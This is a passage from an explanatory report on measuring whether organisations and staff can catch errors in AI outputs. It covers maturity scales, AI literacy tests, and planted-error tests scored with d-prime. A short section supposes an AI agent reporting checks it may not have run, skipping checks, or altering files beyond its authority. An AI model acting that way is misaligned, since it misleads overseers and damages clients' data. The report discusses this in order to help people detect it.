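Level 3 was the usual oversight rating among the eighteen. The level describes the reviewer's place in the process, so the analyst who skims for six minutes and the one who opens the filings would both rate their firm at Level 3.

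On workforce capability, most interviewees described organisations at level 1 or 2. Three described deliberate efforts at level 3, including a bank's monitoring of whether its staff are losing skills. Nobody described level 4 or 5. This is discouraging because level 4 is the first whose description mentions developing the skills to validate AI outputs.

The sample was small, and the researchers recruited partly through their own professional contacts. They derived the scale from the interviews, so interviewees did not choose a level from it themselves. One senior person spoke for each organisation, and senior people may be too pessimistic about their juniors. Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that the top levels are partly guesswork, because they extrapolated several of them from the changes interviewees wanted to see.

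### Averages and weakest items

Suppose the analyst's firm rates itself from 1 to 5 in five areas. It has a thorough AI policy (5), and every analyst has completed a good course (5). It keeps decent records (4) and allows analysts to reject drafts (4). But each analyst has six minutes to review each brief, so the firm gives itself a 1 for reviewer time.

The average is 3.8, which looks good. Some real assessments also combine answers into an overall score. Digital Catapult's *MLOps Maturity Assessment*, from a UK innovation agency, calculates its score from weighted questions. JetStream Security, a software vendor, averages the answers within each domain and then averages the domains. It leaves out unanswered questions so that partial assessments still give a usable result. If the firm used a similar rule for unanswered questions and left reviewer time blank, its score would rise from 3.8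 to 4.5.

Under a weakest-item rule, the firm gets 1, which is closer to the truth than an average would be. Suppose the analyst recognises 95% of wrong figures after comparing them with the filing, and sends back 95% of the briefs in which they recognise one. In six minutes, the analyst can compare only two of the nine figures. If the error is equally likely to be in any of them, the chance of catching it is 2/9 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 20%. The lowest of the three shares, 22%, is much closer to this than their average, 71%, because every step is necessary and a high share at one cannot make up for a low share at another.

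Scoring a firm by its weakest item can still overstate how many errors it catches. If each of the three shares were 70%, the firm would catch only about 34% of errors, although no single step would look alarming.

Setting the overall level by the lowest-rated item can also be too harsh. An organisation can make up for some weaknesses, for example by having a second analyst reliably check what the first has no time for. Adding items also makes it more likely that one careless rating decides the outcome. If an organisation belongs at the same level on all 17 items, and raters independently mark each item too low one time in ten, the chance that at least one is too low is 1 − 0.9¹⁷, or 83%.

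Defra uses a version of the weakest-item rule within each dimension. Its *Scoring & Implementation* requires an organisation to meet all the criteria at a level, and at every level below it, to earn that rating. The sample questions don't quite fit this rule, because the level −1 question for coding is whether the organisation bans AI assistants. An assessor who applied the rule literally would require a ban before awarding level 2. Presumably Defra means the lowest questions as warning signs, and its *Technical Dimensions of AI-SDLC Maturity* describes the questions as samples from an early version. A strict rule also catches only the problems that the questions cover. None of the sample questions on coding, testing and skills is about reviewer time, so the firm's worst problem would not lower its rating on any of the three.

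Bosch and colleagues reject a single score because a higher level on their scale is not necessarily better. For oversight posture, a firm at level 5 supervises its AI less closely than one at level 3, yet an average would give it the higher score if the two were otherwise equal. Bosch and colleagues propose comparing the AI's authority with whatever is supposed to support that authority. They hypothesise, but have not yet tested, that problems follow when the authority exceeds the support.

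That seems the right comparison, but the main list of supports consists of assurance mechanisms, data trustworthiness, architectural containment and oversight posture, while workforce capability appears only as context. This is hard to accept for an organisation that relies on human review, because reviewers who cannot recognise errors provide very little support. A sensible compromise would be to report every dimension separately and set a minimum for the few things that review requires, such as skill, time, access to the evidence and authority to reject outputs.

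### Whether the ratings mean anything

The developers of these five instruments have not shown that organisations with better ratings catch more errors. For the Human Readiness Levels, Yalim and Handley say that validation rests on case studies and theoretical alignment, and that the scale still needs evidence of effects such as fewer human errors. *Implications of Human Reliability Analysis for Human Readiness Levels* says that no one has explored how the scale relates to human reliability analysis, the study of how often and in what ways people err when using a system. The paper proposes using such analysis to set acceptable performance criteria for each level, which would do much to connect the ratings to errors.

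The scale has had more scrutiny than most. Its working group compared it with four existing standards and found similar requirements, which suggests that specialists agree on what to ask. The group also took past projects with a known human problem and looked for the first question that would have exposed it. This second test is weak because people who already know what went wrong can usually find a question that fits, and a set of failures cannot show how often the same questions would have delayed a good system.

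A rating is of little use to a manager if it depends on who fills in the form. Salazar and colleagues describe a small trial in which working-group members each read a historical case and picked the first relevant question. The researchers scored how well these answers agreed with an expert's, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), but their paper doesn't report the result. The raters were also specialists in the field, and choosing the relevant question is easier than judging whether a particular firm has satisfied it. Yalim and Handley warn that criteria such as "appropriate interpretability" have no standard measure, so assessors may apply them differently.

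*A measurement framework to assess software maturity models* argues that the quality of many new software maturity models is questionable until someone assesses them properly, and that organisations can waste resources on a poor one.

In a self-assessment, the manager who set the quota of forty briefs may be the person who answers whether reviewers have enough time, without input from the analyst who runs out of time at brief 25. Ratings can also become publicity. Defra suggests extra assessments when AI advances significantly, to "give the team a win and let the organisation know". A team expecting a win has a reason to interpret its own answers generously, though the practice may be good for morale. Defra also cautions, in *The Road Ahead*, that reaching the top level is not a race. Measures like the number of certificates are especially easy to improve without improving anyone's checking.

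### A record of roles and gaps

These instruments are still worth using, mainly for the weaknesses that organisations admit to. A no to "are your reviewers competent?" is much more believable than a yes, because few managers would invent a weakness in their own department. A yes is easy to give, so it deserves little weight. If a firm fills in the template and finds that nobody has the authority to reject a brief after five o'clock, it can fix that the same day.

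A completed form also records who is responsible for each check before anything goes wrong. If a client later finds a wrong revenue figure, the firm can look up who was supposed to compare it with the filing and how much time was allowed for that. A small firm can write a description of a few pages, but it may not be able to use the full Human Readiness Levels, because Yalim and Handley's version requires experts in both AI engineering and human factors, as well as continued funding for monitoring.

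The forms would be more useful if their questions required figures. "Do reviewers have enough time?" invites an opinion. "How many briefs did each analyst approve yesterday, and how long does a full check take?" gives forty briefs and thirty-four minutes, which means full checks would have taken each analyst nearly 23 hours. Lee, in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, proposes judging the readiness of people who work with AI partly by their results and by whether they follow it when it is wrong or ignore it when it is helpful. No manager can supply those figures from memory, so the firm would have to get them from the analysts' work or by testing the analysts.

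## Questionnaires and knowledge tests for individual staff

The cheapest way for the analyst's firm to learn about its reviewers is to have each of them fill in a form. This can be a self-report measure, in which people rate their own ability, habits or attitudes, or a performance test, in which someone scores their answers against a known standard.

*MAILS* (Carolus, Koch and colleagues, 2023) includes a typical self-report item: "I can assess what the limitations and opportunities of using an AI are." People rate themselves from 0 to 10, and there is no wrong answer. *GLAT* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024) includes a typical test question. An AI tool has summarised a research paper on screen time and children's attention, and students choose whether to accept the summary, ask the tool for more detail, compare the summary with the original paper, or get a second AI tool to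 summarise the paper. About 72% of students in the pilot answered correctly. A correct answer shows only that a student knows to compare a summary with its source, because students didn't have to make the comparison.

A measure is reliable if its scores don't depend much on chance. The same person should score about the same a week later, and questions on the same topic should give consistent results. Researchers usually report that consistency as Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1 and is commonly considered acceptable from 0.7. Asking nearly the same question several times easily produces a high alpha. For example, MAILS has three items about keeping up with new developments in AI, and anyone who gives themselves an 8 on one will probably give the same score on the others.

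A measure is valid for a purpose if its scores mean what users take them to mean. Shoe size can be measured reliably, but it isn't a valid measure of how well someone reviews AI outputs. Researchers assess validity by comparing scores with other evidence, such as another test or people's results on a real task. A test can be a valid measure of what people know about AI and still not predict who will find a wrong revenue figure in an AI output.

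### Rating one's own ability

MAILS, the Meta AI Literacy Scale, has 34 statements about using, understanding, recognising and building AI, about its ethics, and about coping with problems and frustrations. Carolus and colleagues developed it with 300 German-speaking adults in early November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. About a fifth of the participants said they had never used AI.

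The team chose self-ratings because, in the psychological theory they relied on, people's belief that they can do something helps determine whether they will do it. A self-rating may therefore predict who will take up AI and keep using it. That is useful to a firm introducing a new tool, but it has little to do with checking the tool's output. People who rated their AI literacy higher also tended to like AI more, with a correlation of .47 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), so an employer who picked reviewers by their MAILS scores might mostly get people who like AI.

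Carolus and colleagues suggested that a measure of AI literacy could help employers select suitable staff. They also said the most important next step was to validate their own questionnaire, for example against tests, tasks or an expert's judgement.

### Testing what people know about AI

Two members of that team later helped to build a test, the AI Competency Objective Scale (AICOS). Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, started with 282 questions from existing tests and online courses. They dropped most of these, wrote some new ones, tried the resulting 107 on 514 adults in Germany and kept 51. All 51 are multiple-choice, and one is "What is a 'prompt'?"

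AICOS is reliable, with an alpha of .83. Its scores correlated .58 with twelve questions from two earlier tests, but some agreement was likely because Markus and colleagues had drawn on the same tests for AICOS. Scores correlated .42 with a five-question computing quiz. Markus and colleagues call this predictive validity, but participants took the quiz in the same session, and a computing quiz has more in common with AICOS than with reviewing a brief. The researchers acknowledge that AICOS measures only knowledge, which is often a weak guide to behaviour.

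AICOS takes about 22 minutes, so the team later produced a twelve-question version. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of such instruments, reports that the short version has an alpha of .71 and norms from 2,131 German-speaking adults. The median score is 8 out of 12, and scores of 4 and 11 mark roughly the bottom and top 15%. An employer can use these norms to compare an analyst with other adults, but they don't show whether a score of 8 is good enough for checking briefs.

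The Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test (GLAT) has 20 multiple-choice questions and had an alpha of .80 among 355 students. It is most precise for people of somewhat below-average ability, so it is better for deciding who needs a course than for finding the best person in a strong team.

Jin and colleagues went further than the AICOS team by comparing scores with work people did with AI. They recruited 83 students with medical, healthcare or nursing backgrounds to interpret charts of how nurses worked together in a simulated ward. The students did the task alone, then repeated it on new data with help from a chatbot. Jin and colleagues then estimated how well each of several measures predicted the chatbot-assisted score, holding the others constant.

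Students who scored one standard deviation higher on GLAT did .22 standard deviations better with the chatbot. Their own ratings of their skill with ChatGPT did not reliably predict how well they did (the estimate was −.16, which is compatible with no relationship). This is a good reason to test people instead of asking them to rate themselves. But the GLAT result only just reached statistical significance, and Jin and colleagues did not measure general ability, which could raise scores on both the test and the task. They also scored how well students understood the charts, not whether they noticed when the chatbot was wrong.

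### How well self-ratings match test scores

Verí looked for studies in which the same people had rated their AI literacy and taken a test of it, and pooled three correlations between the ratings and the test scores. They were .21 among 120 people, .04 among 514 (the AICOS study) and .05 among 2,131 (the study of the AICOS short form). The pooled correlation was .055, with a 95% interval from −.047 to .156.

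A correlation of .055 makes self-ratings nearly useless for choosing between people. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and an employer picks two people at random, the one with the higher self-rating will also have the higher test score about 52% of the time. At the top of the interval, the figure is about 55%. Little of this weakness comes from unreliable questions, which can make a correlation look weaker than it is. Correcting the AICOS result for the reliability of both measures would raise it only from .04 to .05.

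These results give an employer no grounds for using self-ratings in place of a test. They don't establish that the true correlation is zero, or that it would be as low for other questionnaires or other people. All three studies come from one research programme, used versions of MAILS and had German-speaking participants. The largest has 77% of the weight in the pooled estimate, and its reported figures are inconsistent. A correlation of .05 among 2,131 people should give a p-value of about .02, but the reported value is .11. Verí could not resolve the discrepancy. Without that study, the pooled correlation is .107, with an interval too wide to rule out much (−.747 to .828).

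In another study, of 288 teachers, the twelve correlations between parts of a self-rating and parts of a test were also weak, ranging from .07 to .24. Verí excluded this study from the main analysis because it didn't report the correlation between total scores. Verí also hadn't finished extracting results from other studies that might qualify, so the pooled figure doesn't include all the available findings.

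Self-ratings and test scores can correlate weakly even when people judge themselves accurately. Several MAILS items are about making everyday life easier with AI, and someone who does this daily can honestly answer 9 without knowing how a language model works. Markus and colleagues counted the low correlation in favour of AICOS, as evidence that it measures something other than confidence. Even if self-ratings had matched test scores perfectly, the firm still wouldn't know whether either was related to catching errors.

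### Asking people whether they check

Questions about habits may work better than questions about ability, because people can often say what they usually do even if they can't say how well they do it. Lau, Low and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, developed a 13-item scale of this kind in six studies with 1,341 participants. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. Five statements are about verification, such as "I often check AI content to make sure it is correct and clear." Four are about wanting to understand how AI works, and four are about its wider effects, including those on the environment.

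The total is the average of the three parts, so verification counts for only a third of it. An analyst who answers 5 to every statement about verification and 2 to all the others scores 3, the midpoint of the scale. An employer interested in whether staff can review AI outputs would do better to look at the verification score alone.

When people in Singapore took the questionnaire twice, their total scores correlated .70 after one week and .65 after two. At that level of reliability, the typical error in one person's score is more than half the typical spread between people. The questionnaire is therefore reliable enough to compare large groups, but not to rank two colleagues with similar scores.

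The most useful of the six studies had a fact-checking task. A chatbot interface showed 191 adults twelve statements, half of them true, and they marked each one correct, incorrect or unsure. Half the statements came with a link to a relevant page, and the rest had an irrelevant link, a broken link or no link. People who scored one point higher on the scale were about 7 percentage points more accurate, or a little less than one extra statement out of twelve.

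This is evidence, which the MAILS study did not provide, that people's answers are related to their performance. But the relationship is weak. Scores on the scale accounted for 6% of the variation in accuracy. An employer who used them to pick the better fact-checker of two randomly chosen people would be right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

It is also unclear why high scorers did better. Their advantage was about 10 points on statements without a useful link. Where the evidence was one click away, it was only 3.5 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Lau and colleagues think high scorers looked for evidence elsewhere. But the researchers did not measure what people already knew about the topics, so high scorers may simply have known more. The scoring also counted "unsure" as wrong, so someone who guessed every time would get half the statements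 right on average, while someone who always answered "unsure" would get none. High scorers may have done better because they were less likely to answer "unsure". Questionnaire scores explained only 2% of the variation in how much people said they had verified during the task, which is surprisingly little given that the questionnaire is partly about verification.

Lau and colleagues found no link between scores and a general tendency to describe oneself flatteringly. This is reassuring for research, but their participants took part online with no job at stake. An analyst whose manager will read the form has good reason to agree strongly that checking is important. Lau and colleagues suggest the scale could help identify people who need support, though they say nobody has yet established that it predicts behaviour in applied settings. They also found no reliable link between scores and results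 on a short test of whether people override a tempting wrong answer, but they argue that such tests partly measure numeracy and familiarity with the puzzles.

Another approach is to ask people how they used AI just after they have used it. Verí describes a scale by Hou and colleagues that undergraduates complete after solving a problem with generative AI. It distinguishes reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative behaviour. The team derived these categories from 800 responses, then confirmed them with another 730 and with 1,173 from a second activity. The scale's overall alpha was .84. Asking straight after the task leaves people less to remember, but they are still describing their own behaviour, and those who use AI thoughtlessly may be the least likely to notice it.

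Two studies of student writers, using different scales, show how hard it is to measure reliance on AI. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) assigned each of 382 students to the type on which they scored highest, and put only 17 in the "dependent" group. The scores could not distinguish students who refused to use AI on principle from light, strategic users. In *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026), all 14 students interviewed described several patterns of use that varied with the task. Some said they had depended on AI in the past, but none said they now used it uncritically. They may have changed, or wanted to make a good impression.

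A firm should hesitate to label an analyst "cautious", because the same person may open every filing for the firm's biggest client and only skim the brief for its smallest client.

### Supervising an agent

Most of these questions assume that an AI system produces an answer and a person decides whether to believe it. Suppose the firm replaces its drafting tool with an agent that finds the filings, updates a client spreadsheet and emails the finished brief. The analyst now has to decide what the agent may do. It needs to read filings, but perhaps it should not send anything without approval. If a company restates its results halfway through the job, the analyst has to recognise that the agent's plan is out of date. If the agent overwrites correct figures with wrong ones, the analyst has to choose between repairing the spreadsheet and restoring the last correct copy.

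The agent may finish by reporting that it compared all nine figures with the filings. The analyst should look for evidence that these checks ran, such as a record of the pages the agent opened, and make sure that any failed or skipped checks are visible.

Verí's review of 24 studies found no validated instrument that tests individuals on all of this together, including keeping several agents from interfering with one another and having someone review the work independently of the person or AI that produced it. Some existing measures cover parts of the list. The closest match is probably a scenario test from a US Navy robotics training programme, which revealed more about applied skill than generic AI tests did, but its developers built it for that setting and have not produced general norms. Another set of measures covers preparation, execution and adjustment in teams of people and agents,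 but scores the team, not the individual. Verí's search was targeted rather than exhaustive, and Verí alone judged what each instrument covered, so a suitable test may exist elsewhere.

Multiple-choice questions are unlikely to show whether staff can verify an agent's work, because most people can work out that an agent should not have more access than it needs when asked directly. Verí suggests changing a premise in the middle of a realistic task and observing what people do about the agent's permissions and plan. Assessors would also look at the steps people took, because an agent can reach the right answer after skipping a check or altering a file it had no authority to change.

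### Four layers and no offsetting

Verí proposes that employers combine several measures in a four-layer assessment.

| Layer | What the employer wants to know | Candidate measure |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | What does the person know about AI? | The short AICOS, or GLAT |
| Oversight of claims | Does the person check what an AI system asserts? | The critical thinking scale, with a short verification task |
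| Reliance | How did the person use AI on a realistic task? | The reliance scale |
| Operational challenge | Can the person control an agent in work like their own? | A scenario built for the role |

Under Verí's rule, strength in one layer cannot make up for failure in another. A high knowledge score would not offset giving an agent permission to change files during a read-only task, and a high self-rating would not replace verifying a claim. The rule follows the same reasoning as rating an organisation by its weakest item, and it has the same drawback. If each layer independently fails one competent person in ten by mistake, about 34% of competent people will fail at least one layer.

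Nobody has tested the full assessment. It has no validated pass marks, and no evidence yet shows that it picks better reviewers than a single total score or any one layer would. The fourth layer, which matters most for agents, cannot be used until somebody writes a scenario for each role. Verí presents the scheme as a design for researchers to validate.

The no-offsetting rule is easiest to defend for the operational challenge, because one careless permission can do damage however much the person knows. It is harder to defend for the self-report scales, since anyone who guesses what the employer wants can pass them. That is presumably why Verí adds a verification task to the second layer when demonstrated performance matters. In the foundation layer, the rule could fail an analyst who catches every wrong figure but can't say what a token is, and the firm would lose a good reviewer.

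### Knowing AI and knowing the subject

AI literacy may be the wrong thing to measure first. In the AICOS study, people working in health and care averaged about 27 correct answers out of 51, while people in computing and data science averaged about 32. Those higher scores don't mean that data scientists should be the ones checking a hospital's discharge letters for wrong doses.

Suppose an AI model drafts a supply contract and leaves out the usual cap on the supplier's liability. A reviewer who knows only that language models omit things would be just as suspicious of a perfect draft. To notice the missing cap, they have to know what such a contract normally contains. Similarly, a reviewer has to be able to read X-rays to notice that an AI report has missed a faint fracture.

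Of these studies, only the GLAT study directly compares subject skill with knowledge of AI. In predicting performance on its chatbot task, skill at reading charts had a coefficient of .32, compared with .22 for GLAT scores. Jin and colleagues did not test whether this difference was more than chance, and the task was not error detection, so the result is only a hint that subject skill matters at least as much. Each measure predicted performance with the other held constant, so knowledge of AI may still help in addition to subject skill.

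Knowing how models fail mostly helps staff see where to look. A lawyer who knows that a model can invent a convincing citation has a reason to look it up, and one who knows that models are poor at correcting themselves won't rely on asking the model to check again. A short course can teach this, whereas learning what belongs in a supply contract takes much longer. The short course may be nearly enough for a bounded check, such as confirming that a cited case exists, but not for an unbounded one, such as deciding whether the case supports the argument.

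Experts aren't automatically good reviewers either, since automation complacency affects them as well as novices. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) cites research in which people with more expertise in a field trusted and relied on AI less. They may check its output more carefully, but they may also reject more sound work.

For the earnings briefs, a basic test of subject knowledge would take a few minutes. The firm could give the analyst a second-quarter filing and ask for that quarter's revenue and operating margin. An analyst who answers with the year-to-date total isn't ready to check briefs. Getting both figures right shows that the analyst can read the filing, but not that they can tell which figures in a finished brief to check, since the test questions specify the figures.

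## Tests with planted errors

A firm can test whether an analyst finds errors without being told where to look by planting known errors in some otherwise verified briefs. Because the firm knows which briefs are wrong and where, it can count how many errors the analyst catches.

### Setting up the test

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, give a procedure for testing people with planted errors. They are mainly interested in whether checking skill survives years of automation, but a firm can use the same procedure just to measure how good its analysts are today.

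The firm first specifies the type of error analysts must catch, when they must catch it and what information they will have. For example, it could test whether analysts who have the filing but not the automated checker notice year-to-date totals used in place of quarterly ones before the brief goes to the client. A category like "mistakes in briefs" would be too vague to test.

Next, the firm needs briefs that its analysts have never seen and whose errors, if any, it already knows. People who will not take the test compare every figure in, say, 200 briefs with the filings and settle any disagreements. If the AI model has made enough real errors, the briefs containing them can serve as the faulty cases. If not, somebody plants errors in half of the briefs, much as instructors simulate abnormal events when reactor operators requalify.

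Whoever plants an error in a figure has to change every other figure that depends on it. If they change a company's revenue but not its operating margin, an analyst can find the error by dividing operating profit by revenue, without opening the filing. A second person should confirm that the planted figures are wrong and that nothing else is.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a test of AI systems that review scientific papers, has a useful design. Each paper has one clean copy and three copies with four planted errors each. The errors are of four types (general, mathematical, numerical and citation) and three degrees of severity, and every combination appears once across the three copies. The designers spread the errors out because real papers probably contain few. They warn that severity can be compared only within a type, so a "subtle" citation error may be easier to find than a "clear"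 mathematical one.

The analysts then review some briefs with the automated checker and some without. Nobody should see the same brief twice, because they might remember it. One group therefore uses the checker for the first hundred briefs, and the other group uses it for the second hundred. The firm records a hit when an analyst identifies the planted error, and a false alarm when an analyst rejects a sound brief.

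### From two rates to one number

Each analyst ends up with a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and pairs of rates are awkward to compare. It isn't obvious whether 80% hits with 10% false alarms is better than 90% hits with 25% false alarms. The sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), combines the two:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into the point on a bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(5%) is −1.645. The first analyst has a d′ of 2.12 and the second 1.96, so the first is slightly better at telling faulty briefs from sound ones.

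The formula assumes that every brief leaves the analyst with some impression of how wrong it looks. It also assumes that impressions of sound briefs form one bell curve, that impressions of faulty briefs form another of the same width but centred higher, and that the analyst rejects any brief that looks worse than a certain threshold. d′ is the distance between the two curves. Moving the threshold changes both rates but not d′. For someone who rejects briefs at random, the curves coincide and d′ is 0.

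In Gan and Gan's example, reviewers reject 5% of sound work, which puts the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the middle of the sound curve. Without the checker, they detect 50.0% of errors, so the threshold is also at the middle of the faulty curve. The two middles are therefore 1.645 standard deviations apart.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(hit rate) | z(false-alarm rate) | d′ | d′² |
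|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the checker | 50.0% | 5% | 0 | −1.645 | 1.645 | 2.71 |
| With the checker | 91.1% | 5% | 1.348 | −1.645 | 2.993 | 8.96 |
| Target without the checker | 90% | 5% | 1.282 | −1.645 | 2.926 | 8.56 |

The last d′ is 2.926 rather than 2.927 because of rounding. The target row is for an organisation that wants its people to detect 90% of errors when the checker is down. Working alone, they would need almost the same d′ as they now have with the checker's help. All these figures are illustrative and come from a numerical model, not from measurements in a real organisation.

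A perfect score has to be adjusted because z(100%) is infinite. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, use a standard correction that replaces 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of faulty cases. An analyst who catches 20 errors out of 20 is therefore scored at 97.5%.

A more serious problem is that the two curves often have different widths. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, had 31 airport security officers inspect 128 images under two instructions, one to decide as usual and one to flag bags more readily. The officers' d′ fell under the second instruction, although their ability presumably hadn't changed. It probably fell because some prohibited items are much harder to spot than others, which widens the faulty curve. Wrong figures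 in briefs also vary in how hard they are to spot.

Sterchi and colleagues recommend also reporting an index that allows for this:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

In this formula, s is the width of the curve for sound items divided by the width of the curve for faulty ones. The suggested value for X-ray inspection is 0.5 when testers can't estimate s from their own data. When s is 1, the index equals d′.

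Gan and Gan note that an organisation that loses its checker can compensate by accepting more false alarms. In their example, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases detection from 50.0% to 78.9%. If s were 0.5, the same change would increase detection only to about 66%. A firm that plans to rely on stricter review during an outage should therefore test its analysts while they are reviewing that strictly.

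### Separating the analyst from the checker

The last column of the table shows d′² because, in the model, independent sources of evidence add up in d′² and not in d′. Subtracting the people's contribution of 2.71 from the total of 8.96 leaves 6.25 for the checker. People without the specialist training would contribute 0.25, so specialist skill accounts for 2.46 of the 2.71. The 90% target would require 8.31 from skill, about 3.4 times as much.

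The unaided score shows whether analysts have the skill to find the errors. To learn whether they stop using that skill when the checker is on, the firm also has to score the checker alone on the same briefs.

In the example, the checker has a d′ of 2.5 by itself (a d′² of 6.25), so at 5% false alarms it would catch about 80% of errors. Analysts who fully combined its evidence with their own would catch 91.1%. If a firm found that its analysts caught only 77% with the checker on, their d′² would be about 5.7, and the checker would have added 3.0 out of a possible 6.25. These analysts would do slightly worse than the checker alone, even though their unaided scores show that they have something to add.

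Deference to the checker is one explanation for such a shortfall, but the comparison is fair only under certain conditions. The analysts and the checker must have independent evidence. If the same source document misleads both, the total will be lower even if nobody defers. The checker should report a graded score, such as the probability of a mismatch, because a pass or fail loses information. The two curves must also have equal widths. A gain larger than the checker's own score suggests that people and the checker complement each other, perhaps because its highlights help experts decide where to look.

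Gan and Gan note that the size of the shortfall measures overlap and deference together. To help separate them, the firm could take the planted errors that the checker missed and compare how often analysts caught them with the checker off and with it on. If analysts caught half of these errors alone and almost none when the checker was on but silent, they were probably deferring to it. If they missed the errors either way, the problem is skill or overlap. Silence from a good checker is evidence that a brief is sound, so some drop is reasonable and only a steep one should worry the firm.

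The checker alone is also worth scoring again on new work. If its d′ falls, it may have stopped working properly on the current briefs without anyone noticing.

### How many briefs a test needs

With 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, the example's d′ has a standard error of about 0.25, so results from repeated tests of equally good reviewers would typically vary by roughly that much. The standard error of d′² is about 0.8, which is small enough to distinguish the reviewers' 2.71 from the 8.56 they would need to catch 90% of errors.

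In Gan and Gan's example, reviewers' d′² falls by 0.37 in one period without practice, which would lower detection from 50% to about 45%. A single test of this size would usually miss such a small decline. Adding clean cases makes the test more precise, because a hundred clean briefs produce only about five false alarms at a 5% false-alarm rate. With 400 clean briefs, the standard error of d′ falls to 0.16.

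Small tests are much less precise. An analyst who rejects 16 of 20 faulty briefs and 8 of 80 sound ones has a d′ of 2.12, but the standard error is about 0.37, so the true value could easily be from 1.4 to 2.9. A manager who ranked two analysts on tests this small would often get the order wrong.

Large tests take a lot of time. If a full check takes 34 minutes, one analyst would need about 113 hours to check 200 briefs. Ten analysts could each check 20, which would give a usable score for the team but wouldn't show who needs help. The firm could also plant errors in everyday work. If an analyst checks 14 briefs a day and one in ten has a planted error, they would need about 71 working days to see 100 planted errors, and their skill might change in that time.

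### False threats in airport X-rays

Airports have planted errors in everyday work for years. A threat image projection system inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into images of passengers' bags, and screening officers get feedback on whether they spotted the planted items. Many countries require this. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they can resume screening (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

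Officers at the airport in the study caught 88% of the inserted threats. The researchers then asked 51 officers to rate how realistic 600 of the images were. The officers judged 34% unrealistic, either because the threat was in an odd position (such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe) or because no attacker would have left it there. The problem was mostly with loose items in trays, where 65% of the images were judged unrealistic, compared with 8% for threats inside bags.

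Unrealistic threats are probably easier to find, so the 88% likely overstates the share of real threats the officers would catch. The scores are more useful for comparing officers, because those who do better on inserted threats also do better on a certification test. But each score is only a hit rate, so an officer could raise it by sending more bags for a hand search.

Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest inserting more threats into bags and, where officers can't see the actual bag, using images that were combined and inspected in advance. They would still put some threats among loose items so that officers keep looking there. For briefs, the equivalent is to copy errors that the AI model has made. The firm could then show analysts a mixture of real and planted errors and ask which are which. If the analysts can tell, the planted errors need to be more realistic.

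Even realistic planted errors test only for the kinds of error someone thought to plant. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI review systems. The best system caught 71, and the systems together caught 93. In the seven cases they all missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of changing it. People may be better at noticing omissions, but a firm that plants only wrong figures won't learn from its tests whether its analysts would notice that a brief leaves out the sale of a division.

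### Test sets for mammogram readers

In breast screening, the usual test is a set of past mammograms whose outcomes are known. Everyone who reads screening mammograms in the UK must take part in the PERFORMS scheme, which issues sets of 60 difficult cases twice a year. Scores on these sets can reflect a reader's experience. *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers* (Chen, 2016) found that 59 new readers detected 72% of the cancers in one set, while 726 experienced readers averaged 86%.

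Other PERFORMS sets have tested for false alarms. In October 2021 the scheme offered an optional set designed to help readers recognise features that don't need further investigation. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening readers?*, report that 409 readers took it. Among the 317 who also took ordinary sets before and after, the share of women they would have recalled was significantly lower afterwards, which is an improvement only if they still found the cancers.

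The scheme has also scored an AI system alone on the cases people read, which is necessary for the comparison with a checker. According to *AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms*, a report from the Radiological Society of North America, the system detected 91% of cancers and correctly cleared 77% of normal cases. The 552 human readers averaged 90% and 76%. The result is weak evidence of how those readers would perform with the AI's findings in front of them.

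Breast screening also offers some of the best evidence on whether test scores predict performance at work. Chen and colleagues say PERFORMS accurately reflects real-life reading. The American evidence is weaker. *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) compared the test results of 83 radiologists with their clinical records. The correlation between the share of cancers they detected in the test and in the clinic was 0.46 on sets with 15 hard-to-see cancers, and close to zero on sets with 30 cancers.

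Some of that weakness must come from the clinical records. Over three years, each radiologist had read an average of only 26 mammograms from women with cancer, which is a small sample for judging a detection rate. Even so, the comparison between sets suggests that a test with a few hard-to-find errors predicts everyday performance better than one with many obvious errors.

An Australian study, *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, followed 41 readers around the year of their first test. Those who found more of the cancers in the test tended to improve more in their real work (a correlation of 0.69). The readers who improved most had raised more false alarms on the test, so some promising readers could have failed a test with a strict limit on false alarms.

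Readers may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) found that nine experienced radiologists did better in the clinic than in a study using the same mammograms, perhaps because their decisions in the study could not affect a patient. But an analyst whose job depends on the test result might well check more figures during the test than in ordinary work.

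The firm can deal with this by running two tests. An announced test with enough time gives an idea of how many errors analysts can catch, while planting errors in everyday work shows how many they catch under normal conditions. An analyst who catches 90% in the first test and 40% in the second probably doesn't need a course on reading filings. The manager should look first at the analyst's quota, and then at whether the analyst is paying attention.

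### Hidden questions in data labelling

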